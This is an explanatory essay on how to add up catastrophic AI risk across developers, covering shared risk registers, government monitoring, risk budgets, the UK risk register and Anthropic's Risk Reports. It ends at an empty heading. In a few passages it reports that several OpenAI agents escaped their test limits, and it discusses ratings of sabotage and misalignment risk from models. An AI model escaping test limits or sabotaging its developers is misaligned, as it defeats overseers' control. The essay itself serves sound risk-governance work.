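# Adding up AI risk across developers: proposals for industry-wide and government-held accounts

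## What an aggregate risk account is and why company reports do not supply one

An aggregate risk account is a regularly updated record and estimate of the catastrophic risk that all the leading AI developers together impose on the world. Few bodies have tried to produce one. Instead, each company assesses its own models and decides whether the risk from them is acceptable. Several companies can each conclude, carefully and in good faith, that their own risk is acceptable without anyone judging whether the total is. For illustration, suppose five companies each accept a 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the public faces a nearly 5 percent chance per year of at least one disaster.

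### Basic terms

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them have a safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from their own models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A typical framework names capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon, and commits the company to test whether its models are approaching them.

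*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. Catastrophic risk is harder to define because the threshold changes. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), reserves the term for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Anyone adding up the risks in company reports would first have to settle on one meaning.

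A company can express risk in absolute or marginal terms. Absolute risk is all the risk that a model, a developer or the whole industry poses after safeguards. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes several baselines in use: human performance on the same task, the state of the world in an earlier year, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. It found that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to the competitor baseline in their frameworks, explicitly or implicitly.

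Company reports that use the competitor baseline do not show the total risk. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, any one of which could guide an attacker through the same plot. Each company can truthfully report that its own model adds almost nothing, since the attacker could use either of the other two. The three reports add up to almost zero, yet the attacker might have failed if none of the three models had been available. More careful reporting would not fix this, because each report is already correct for the baseline it uses.

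Williams and colleagues give further reasons why risk can climb while every marginal figure stays small. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people using a poorly protected model, so a second company that relaxes its safeguards still adds risk. Two models with different strengths can be more dangerous together than either is alone. Small increases that each look tolerable can also accumulate unnoticed. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) share this last concern in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Their unsolved problems include how to describe risk in a way that is comparable between companies and captures its accumulation across the industry.

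Some company reports partly address total risk. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months that assesses the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and defends its own decisions partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of its rivals in the report. But this comparison is one company's view of the others. Williams and colleagues point out that developers may keep details of their safeguards confidential, and that outsiders may not be able to infer them from a model's behavior.

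### An omission noted in 2024

Critics noticed the gap when the first safety frameworks were about a year old. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examined Anthropic's original framework as a tool for measuring risk. Because catastrophic risk cannot be observed directly, Anthropic inferred it from things it could observe, such as results on weapons-related tests and the findings of red teams (people who attack a model to expose its weaknesses), and then sorted each model into a safety level.

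Kasirzadeh identified six problems with the instrument, the first being that it assessed one model at a time. Several models could each stay below the threshold for catastrophic risk but cross it together. An attacker might combine models that testers had found safe individually, or automation across many parts of society might build up to a danger that no single system poses. Kasirzadeh later argued, in discussing accountability, that a developer that evaluates each model in isolation may miss how risks compound across systems and so assign a model too low a safety level.

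Anthropic's 2023 definition shows how the omission came about. It covered devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have occurred without it. With the three interchangeable models, the attack would have gone ahead if any one of them had been missing, so read literally, the definition requires no company to count it. The problem extends beyond Anthropic, since Koessler and colleagues take the same "but-for" test from law as the minimum standard for deciding which harms a risk limit should cover.

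As a partial remedy, Kasirzadeh suggested simulators that predict how models might interact, but warned against relying on them alone. The paper's broader recommendations were to revise the frameworks with a wider range of experts, supplement them with other risk management schemes, and build them into regulation. It did not recommend a running total for the industry. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute that is deeply pessimistic about advanced AI, goes further by saying that risk managers should estimate the total risk to society from a given approach to AI and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. These estimates would be absolute, but each would cover a single approach rather than the sum across companies.

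### Four ways to fill the gap

The most modest idea is a shared risk register. A risk register is a list that gives each risk an owner, a likelihood, a severity, a set of safeguards and a review date. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from older safety-critical industries, proposes that every AI developer keep one that also records the level of risk before and after safeguards, the warning indicators that staff track, and an action plan. That register is internal to one company and informs its employees. A shared version would put developers' entries side by side, so that a reader could see, for instance, that four companies all depend on the same kind of filter to stop the same kind of attack.

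The shared register extends the published idea. The closest published proposals are general calls for cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues for joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources, and treats antitrust law as the main obstacle. Current practice is even further from a shared register. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they share risk information with their peers and with governments. The chipmaker NVIDIA earned 50 percent for a framework that provides for incident-sharing mechanisms and warnings through its security bulletin. Such warnings are useful, but they go out after a problem has come to light, while a register would also include risks that have not yet produced an incident.

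A government assessment of combined capability would instead examine what someone could do with all the available models together. It would produce periodic findings, for example that three developers' models, used in sequence, now cover every stage of an attack that no single model fully covers. The idea descends from *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), which urged governments to build their own capacity to measure the capabilities and effects of AI across the sector. Under that proposal, officials would assess how mature the technology was in areas of policy interest, using only what any ordinary customer could obtain. The emphasis on models in combination comes from later warnings by Kasirzadeh and by Williams and colleagues, neither of whom asked for a government assessment in this form.

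There is a good reason to give this task to governments. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. Estimating the chance of an attack requires both kinds of knowledge. The customer-level access Whittlestone and Clark had in mind would probably not be enough for this today, since it would reveal little about models that companies use only internally.

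Continuous ecosystem monitoring would produce data over time, whereas an assessment covers a single point in time. Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement so that changes become visible. The monitoring data would cover capabilities, safeguards, use and incidents across many developers' models, including open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. This proposal has the broadest published backing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) organized safety research into development, assessment and control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, added societal resilience as a fourth area and put ecosystem monitoring first within it. The contributors estimate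 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer has no reliable way to see what they do with it.

The Singapore document is a research agenda, and its contributors state that it is not a policy document. Their agreement shows that many experts think the methods are worth developing, not that any government has agreed to run the system. Current monitoring is patchy. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), AI providers monitor their own systems, while public incident databases and market-surveillance authorities track the wider field, mainly through media reports and public disclosures. These trackers will tend to miss anything that never becomes public.

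A collective risk budget would go furthest, because it would limit total risk over a stated period and might divide that limit among developers. *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical framework for estimating AI risk, uses the phrase differently, to mean the budget of a single AI system, shared among its datasets, hardware and models. The closest published proposal for the industry as a whole is *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026). Under this proposal, a regulator would cap the computing power available for high-stakes training runs in a given period, and developers would need tradable permits to use that computing power. A multiplier informed by independent evaluators would let a developer with strong safeguards use fewer permits for the same run.

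Christoph concedes that computing power is not harm, but it can be counted, while a cap on risk itself would need the estimate that an aggregate account is supposed to supply. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate actors to decide how much AI risk is acceptable. Neither work goes as far as proposing that a regulator set a limit in units of risk and divide it among companies.

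Independent evaluators outside government have started to assess aggregate risk. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set the goal of judging whether the industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control, and a pilot with four companies followed in early 2026.

### Whether a total would guide any decision

A skeptic might agree that nobody has estimated the total risk but doubt that it is worth estimating. A developer controls only its own models. When its staff decide whether to add a safeguard or delay a release, they need to know the marginal risk, meaning how much that choice would change the risk. Knowing that the industry poses a 6 percent risk rather than a 3 percent one would not show them which filter to install. Anthropic has moved toward this view, dropping its earlier commitment to reduce its own absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever competitors do.

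The doubt is stronger because the numbers are poor. Koessler and colleagues note that past incidents supply little data, so estimators must rely on modeling and expert judgment, and that companies facing a limit have a reason to report low figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Even assuming that companies and governments adopt cost-effective safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 5 percent for all 24 risks and above 10 percent for five of them. Their estimates agreed with those of forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten, which shows how rough a field-wide judgment can be. The estimates also were not based on company reports, so they do not show which developer should change what.

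A published total might even do harm, because companies could use a high official figure to excuse their own recklessness. Koessler and colleagues worry that if companies take into account the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Still, governments can act on a total in ways that no company can. They can bind every developer to the same rule, pay for defenses against the most likely attacks, or prepare emergency services. How much of this is worth doing depends on the size of the combined risk. Whittlestone and Clark compare AI measurement to inflation statistics, which governments use to manage the economy although no shop or factory controls inflation. Similarly, the European Union capped carbon emissions in 2005 although no power plant controls the total. By Christoph's account, emissions covered by the cap have since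 fallen by roughly 47 percent.

Comparing AI risk to carbon emissions makes the case for a risk total look stronger than it is, because inspectors can measure emissions at the smokestack but no instrument measures AI risk. Estimates of AI risk might be wrong by a factor of ten, so a government could not use them to divide a budget finely. It could still use them for coarser choices, such as whether AI-enabled biological attacks deserve as much preparation as natural pandemics.

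The skeptic also overlooks that companies' own rules already depend on estimates of total risk. Anthropic's policy requires extra analysis when the company judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies on a marginal argument, so Anthropic has to estimate the total. OpenAI's 2025 framework, as Williams and colleagues describe it, lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, so OpenAI has to estimate how the total would change. Each company currently makes its estimate alone, with incomplete knowledge of its rivals. The skeptic is right that a total cannot determine which safeguards a company should use, but a shared, independent estimate would at least replace these private guesses. Anthropic thinks that third parties governing all relevant frontier developers would probably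 be the best way to implement its industry-wide safety recommendations.

To produce an account that a government could use, someone first has to define which harms and which developers count, obtain estimates that are comparable across companies, and add them in a way that allows for shared failures. A limit can only come after that, since nobody can sensibly divide a total before estimating it. Reporting laws and outside evaluators also have to provide the information, competition law has to let developers share it, and trade secrets and dangerous technical details need protection. Finally, some institution has to hold the account and keep it up to date.

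## Deciding what to count and building a shared risk register

Before asking companies for figures, whoever keeps an aggregate risk account has to decide which harms to include, how severe they must be, what period to cover, and which developers and models to count. Two accounts with different scopes can produce very different totals even when the actual risks are the same.

### Which harms

Developers already share a short list of harms. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It reports that every member's safety framework covers at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behavior, such as an AI system acting against human intentions or rapidly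 improving itself. This list is a practical starting point because companies already assess their models in these areas. But a company may leave out one of the domains, so anyone adding up the reports should not count a missing figure as zero.

The Forum also lists four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework: the model makes the harm more likely than existing tools such as search engines do, the harm could be very large, there is a credible pathway to it, and it could be instantaneous or irreversible once triggered. The last feature tends to exclude slow harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six risks. Three roughly match the Forum's domains, and the others are gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Chin also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers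 harmful manipulation. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts named competitive dynamics, power centralization and false information among the five most likely sources of the most severe harms over the next five years.

An account limited to the Forum's domains could therefore show a steady total while people gradually handed important decisions to AI systems they could no longer overrule. Copying every item from the longer lists would instead inflate the total, because some items overlap. Competition between developers does much of its damage by making other disasters more likely, for instance when a company rushes out a model with weak protection against hackers. An account with separate entries for competition and cyberattacks would count the same attack twice.

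Chin's method suggests a way around this. It breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For CBRN weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. If every entry in the account has to include an event, competition is recorded as a cause within other entries.

Slow harms are hard to list in a risk register because they have no single event to name. The UK government faces the same difficulty in its national risk assessment and treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The Cabinet Office's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers such risks separately from the register of sudden emergencies. Officials responsible for each emergency risk must show how chronic risks make it worse, which links the two lists. An AI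 account could likewise give likelihoods for events and include a linked list of trends without annual probabilities.

### Severity and period

Official and academic definitions of catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a thousand. According to the Forum, the UK's national register uses the word for events that kill more than 1,000 people or cause tens of billions of pounds of damage. Chin's example is several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. A low threshold includes events for which some evidence exists, but smaller, more common disasters may then dominate the total. With a high threshold, the account covers only scenarios that nobody has seen, for which estimates are weakest.

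If each entry has a severity band, the register doesn't need one threshold for every purpose. A reader can compute one total for events that kill thousands and another for events that kill millions. The UK scores impact from 1 to 5, but its top band is too broad for this use, and an account of AI risk would have to divide it further. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a failure of the drinking water supply and a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill both score 5.

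The period matters because the same percentage implies a different annual risk over different lengths of time. The UK assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, because it considers malicious threats to change faster. For example, a 4 percent chance over two years is about 2 percent a year, while a 4 percent chance over five years is about 0.8 percent a year. Both fall into the UK's 1 to 5 percent likelihood band. The difference is tolerable in a planning document, but an account that added such figures without converting them would be wrong by more than a factor of two.

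Using the same one-year period for every entry would make the entries possible to add up, and a short period suits a technology that changes quickly. But a decision a company makes this year could cause harm in year three, outside the period its entry covers. The entry for an open-weight model, in particular, has to carry over into every later period, because people keep their copies after the developer has moved on.

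### Which developers and which models

Companies that volunteer, such as the Forum's members, are the easiest to count. A voluntary list will tend to miss the least careful developers, so the total will be too low, and a company could lower it further by leaving the list.

A capability threshold is harder to avoid. In February 2024, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* proposed to identify the few developers that needed new rules by combining the computing power used in training with results on capability tests. Computing power alone would miss a developer that had found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less of it, and capability tests can't be run until the model exists. The same document says that powerful but narrow systems, such as models specialized in biology, might need different measures. An account of CBRN risk that left them out would miss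 some of the tools an attacker could use alongside a general-purpose model. The reporting laws in California and the EU each define who must report, so an account built on their data would cover only the developers those laws include.

The account should include foreign developers whose models can cause harm in the country keeping it. Otherwise the country's total risk would appear to fall whenever customers switched from a domestic model to a foreign one. But a government may have no power to demand information from a company abroad. In that case, the account's keeper could estimate the risk itself by testing the public model, and mark the entry as an outsider's judgment. The UK already has some of the capacity to do this. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) says the country's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists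 and argues that the government cannot rely solely on developers to assess the risks.

A workable rule would count released models, plus any internal model that has crossed one of the developer's own capability thresholds or that staff use for substantial work. Counting only released models would be simpler, and the public can see which those are, but it would miss models that cause trouble before release. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan, raised reports that several OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits in July 2026. Counting every internal model would also work badly, because a company may save a great many versions during training, and an entry for each would make the important ones hard to find. Developers should find the proposed rule manageable, since many of their frameworks already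 apply to training decisions as well as to release.

Leaving open-weight models out of the register would hide the risk that remains even if every company with a closed model tightened its safeguards. If the register includes them, the developer can answer for the decision to release the weights, but not for later use that it can't see or stop. A public body that can strengthen society's defenses would have to take responsibility for that use.

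### Counting by model or by company

Counting by model assigns risk at the level where testers can measure it and shows which model needs attention. But if a company offers three similar models and an attacker could use any of them, counting each one separately exaggerates the risk. Counting by company avoids this and captures company-wide protections, such as security against model theft. However, a single figure for the company can hide that one old model accounts for most of the risk.

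Neither method deals with resale. Suppose a model has a 0.4 percent chance per year of enabling a catastrophe, and its developer and two cloud companies all sell access to it. If each of the three reports 0.4 percent, a simple sum gives 1.2 percent, three times the true figure. In a fictional example from the UK's 2024 document, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British company, which built it on a foreign developer's model, and the tool turns out to discriminate. All three firms could log the same flaw. Ignoring the resellers would also be a mistake, because one of them might run the model with weaker filters than the developer does.

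The best solution is probably to organize the register by event. Each event gets one entry, with a line for each model that could contribute to it. The company that developed the model owns that line. Resellers appear on the line as sales channels, with a note of any safeguards they have changed.

### A worked entry

The table below shows how two developers' entries for one event might merge. The companies, the event and all the figures are invented. The likelihood row shows how much each model raises the chance of the event above that model's stated baseline.

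| Field | Developer A | Developer B | Merged entry, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Model can find and exploit flaws in industrial control software | Same | One hazard, with a line for each model |
| Event | Attackers shut down a region's drinking water for a week | Same | One event |
| Severity | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 | Disputed; sent to expert panel |
| Period | One year | Two years | One year |
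| Baseline | Rivals' current models | Tools available in January 2023 | January 2023; A must restate its figure |
| Likelihood | 0.1% | 1% | A: pending. B: unassessed since June 2026 (last figure about 0.5%) |
| Sales channels | Own service | Own service and cloud company C | C listed under B's model |
| Safeguards | Identity checks; misuse filter from supplier X | Misuse filter from supplier X | Both depend on supplier X |
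| Warning signs | Rise in blocked requests about control software | None given | B asked to track the same sign |
| Owner | Named head of cyber safeguards | "Security team" | Water ministry owns the event; B must name a person |
| Review date | March 2027 | June 2026 | B's line has expired |

Some rows are easy to merge. The two companies describe the same hazard and event, and converting B's likelihood to a single year is simple arithmetic. Cloud company C may have filed its own report of the same danger, but that report is listed as a channel under B's model and isn't counted separately.

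The severity scores conflict because the companies made different assumptions about the world outside them. Suppose A assumed that tankers would bring water within two days, while B assumed that tankers could not meet demand. Neither company is well placed to know which is right. The UK's procedure for national risks would help, because independently chaired panels of technical and scientific experts review the assessments.

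The likelihoods cannot be merged yet. Averaging 0.1 percent and 0.5 percent would give a meaningless 0.3 percent, since A's figure is small partly because B's model is available to the same attackers. A must first restate its estimate against the fixed baseline. The Forum sees a disadvantage in fixed baselines, which could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. This objection applies to using them to decide whether a company may release a model, but much less to using them to record the risk. The Forum itself also warns that a baseline that moves with the market can lead to "risk creep."

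The safeguards row may be the most useful. Each company knew it relied on supplier X, but only the merged entry shows that one faulty update could weaken both companies' defenses at once.

### What the UK has tried

The UK's National Risk Register is the closest public model for such a document. The 2026 edition, published in July, contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. Each describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario," the worst plausible version of the risk after assessors exclude highly unlikely extremes. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each risk has a lead government department, which assesses its likelihood and impact. The published register is the public version of a classified assessment. The same arrangement would suit an AI register containing details useful to attackers.

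Two features of the UK register would need to change for AI. It sets aside highly unlikely extremes, which makes sense in planning for floods, but an account of catastrophic AI risk is largely meant to cover those extremes. Its lowest likelihood band also includes everything below 0.2 percent, so risks of 1 in 600 and 1 in 600,000 get the same likelihood rating.

The government also planned a register specifically for AI. In its February 2024 document, it promised to consult that year on a "cross-economy AI risk register" that would give regulators, departments and outside groups a "single source of truth." The register would cover AI risks across the whole economy, not just those imposed by frontier developers. Later in 2024, someone in Parliament asked how many risks it held. The reply, republished by Parallel Parliament, a website of parliamentary records, gave no number. According to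 the reply, the register belonged to the Central AI Risk Function, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and publication would begin from spring 2024.

The register exists, and Jarvis (2026) describes it in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer from February, as covering the full spectrum of AI risks to the UK, including scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis did not mention a published version. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep central logs of their own AI risks and share them with the central risk team. This is a working example of pooling entries, though the departments use AI rather than develop it.

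Later in 2026 the government abolished the department that owned the register. The department's official page, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, lists three successors but no new owner for the register. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that the new AI minister's responsibilities were split between two departments and that coordination across government would become much harder.

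The Forum's 2025 report describes how developers voluntarily share information through disclosure forums, conferences and partnerships. A company can learn about a danger through these channels, but they do not by themselves produce a shared register.

### Lists without totals

A risk register lists risks for comparison but does not add them up. The UK plots its risks on a grid of likelihood and impact, which helps officials decide what to prepare for first, but the positions on the grid are too coarse to add. Suppose ten independent events all fall in the band of 1 to 5 percent over the same period. The chance that at least one happens is about 10 percent if they are all at the bottom of the band and about 40 percent if they are all at the top. Real risks are also unlikely to all be independent. The UK guide warns that a national power outage can cause failures in water, communications and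 transport.

This hardly matters to emergency planners, because they prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. But an aggregate risk account needs a total, so its register has to keep the underlying ranges as well as the bands, and also record dependencies such as supplier X.

The register also has to stay current. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first edition to draw on a "dynamic" process in which officials reassess risks more regularly. An AI register could go further by giving every line an expiry date. Once the date passed, the old figure would drop out of the current total and the line would show as unassessed, as B's does in the example. Without expiry dates, readers couldn't tell whether a company's risks had stopped changing or it had just stopped updating its entries. The keeper could also publish the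 number of expired and ownerless lines next to the total.

Expiry dates help reviewers find entries that nobody has updated, but not scenarios that were wrong from the start. Before Covid-19, the UK based the worst-case pandemic scenario in its national risk assessment on influenza. The Cabinet Office has since broadened its approach to cover all five routes of transmission. An AI register could fail in the same way if every developer based its cyberattack entry on the last attack it had seen, so reviewers should check that an entry still describes the right event before they update the event's likelihood.

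## Getting comparable estimates from each developer

A shared register needs a likelihood for every entry, but developers seldom publish one. They publish safety frameworks and, for new models, system cards with test results. From these, a reader can usually learn what a model did in tests, but not how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 51 percent overall, but only 28 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk a company will accept and how it measures that risk. None of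 the twelve frameworks states the risk the company will tolerate as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

The scores warrant some caution because the researchers work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They also judged only the frameworks, so a company with careful but unpublished practices would score badly. These limits matter less for the finding that the frameworks lack probabilities, which anyone can check by reading them. But the study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten.

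### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic based version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, on the view that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It reasons that if one company paused to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates the measures it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

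The policy's main product for outside readers is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic must describe, for each threat, the evidence about its models' capabilities and behavior, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic must then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The report would fill most of the fields in a register entry, though not necessarily the likelihood.

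When Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies on a marginal argument, it must make the comparison with rivals described earlier and also explain how that comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The policy sets no threshold for high risk, so Anthropic itself determines when the extra analysis is required.

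Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, the first under the new policy, uses "absolute" risk in an unusual sense, to mean the risk the industry would impose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. This is a good test of whether Anthropic's practices would be safe if everyone adopted them, but it does not measure the actual total, which would be higher if other companies had weaker safeguards. The report's "marginal" risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from everyone else's. An aggregate account could not use either figure as Anthropic's share of the actual total.

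In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, the research organization that published the brief by Williams and colleagues, welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency. But it noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting, and worried that other companies would use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Why "very low" cannot be added

Anthropic (2026) says on its website that its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models," but the February report gave its conclusions in words. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low." It rated the risks from sabotage by its own models and from help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible." It rated the risk from help with novel chemical and biological weapons low, with substantial uncertainty.

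Verbal ratings are even harder to add than the UK register's likelihood bands, which have numerical limits. If "very low" covered anything below 1 percent a year, ten independent risks with that rating could total almost nothing or nearly 10 percent. Another company might put the boundary elsewhere, and readers couldn't convert one scale into the other.

The meaning of a label can also drift within one company. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, as "very low, but higher than for previous models," so the label barely changed even though the risk had risen. In June, Anthropic wrote in the Claude Mythos 5 system card that its assessment "remains that risk is low." In August, it announced a move from "very low" to "low," which it attributed to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Someone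 who followed only the labels could not tell whether the rise came in June or August, or how large it was.

A rating can also rest on a mistaken belief about safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these chats from May 2025 to April 2026, including when Anthropic issued its February ratings. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, notes that the company also retroactively raised a February rating from "very low" to "low." By the company's own later judgment, an aggregate account that had copied the original rating would have understated the risk for about six months.

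### Turning ratings into numbers

Modeling a scenario is one way to estimate risk. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes a simple model that converts the results of capability tests into a yearly probability, using historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. Suppose AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The modeled annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would then rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. The added risk is 12,000 expected deaths per year, which implies roughly 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic.

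Such a model suits an aggregate account because several developers can enter their own test results into it. Differences between the outputs would then reflect differences between the AI models rather than how optimistic each company's staff are.

The drawback is that uncertainty compounds across steps. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's August report estimated the risk of novel biological weapons in three steps. It gave each threat actor a 1 to 10 percent chance of attempting to build one, each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of success, and each finished weapon a 5 to 20 percent chance of use per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 per actor, and the high ends give 1 in 500. With ten such actors, the chance per decade is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the range Mowshowitz reports. The top of this range is 400 times the bottom, although each step's range spans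 at most a factor of ten.

Mowshowitz also thinks the probabilities for several of the steps are too low, particularly the chance that someone would use a finished weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the probabilities is also a problem if the same facts affect more than one step. For example, a government determined enough to start such a program is probably more likely than average to finish it.

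In structured expert judgment, researchers ask many experts the same precisely worded question and combine their answers. *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* used this method alongside a risk model, in a 2025 pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters about self-spreading malicious programs. When respondents assumed that AI had made the skill to write elite exploits widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Conditional questions like this suit an aggregate account because experts can estimate the danger of a capability without confidential information about any company. Testers then determine which models have that capability.

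Expert surveys still produce figures that are hard to combine. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the 272 experts in the survey described earlier gave a 12 percent chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. They also gave a 12 percent chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Adding the two figures would count some attacks twice, because dangerous capabilities also include help with building chemical or biological weapons.

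Estimates are comparable only when every developer estimates the same event, severity and period. The survey's 12 percent chance by 2030 is roughly 3 percent a year, about fifteen times the high end of Anthropic's range for novel weapons (0.2 percent a year) and three times the bioterrorism model's 1.0 percent. These figures measure different risks. The survey counted any event with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, Anthropic considered well-resourced groups that create something much worse than Covid-19, and the model covers lone attackers.

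The keeper of the account could ask each developer for low, central and high estimates, with the reasoning behind each, and have one panel review them all. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a precedent for a single assessor working across companies. A shared panel would still make mistakes, but it would tend to make the same ones for every developer. If it assumed twice as many attackers as exist, each developer's estimate would be about double what it should be. The estimates would still be comparable with one another, but their total would also be about double the correct figure.

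### How far an outside reviewer agrees

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports give some evidence of how far to trust a developer's own conclusions. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research, where Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe "very low." METR agreed with the rating but found that Anthropic's evidence did not support it.

Much of the problem was with a survey about how people at Anthropic used the model. METR objected to its sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. In its wider argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on Anthropic's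 evidence alone, but it was persuaded by other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

METR had been more positive about a different report two months earlier. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), it found the evidence generally clear, though it asked for more analysis in places.

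An account that only marked the February rating as "externally reviewed" would leave out most of this information. The entry should give the reviewer's own estimate and the evidence behind it, because a rating that depends on later tests may not carry over to the next model. Reviews this deep may also be hard to get from every company. METR saw material that Anthropic had not published, and Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a report covers a model past its automated-research threshold and contains significant redactions.

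### Choosing a baseline

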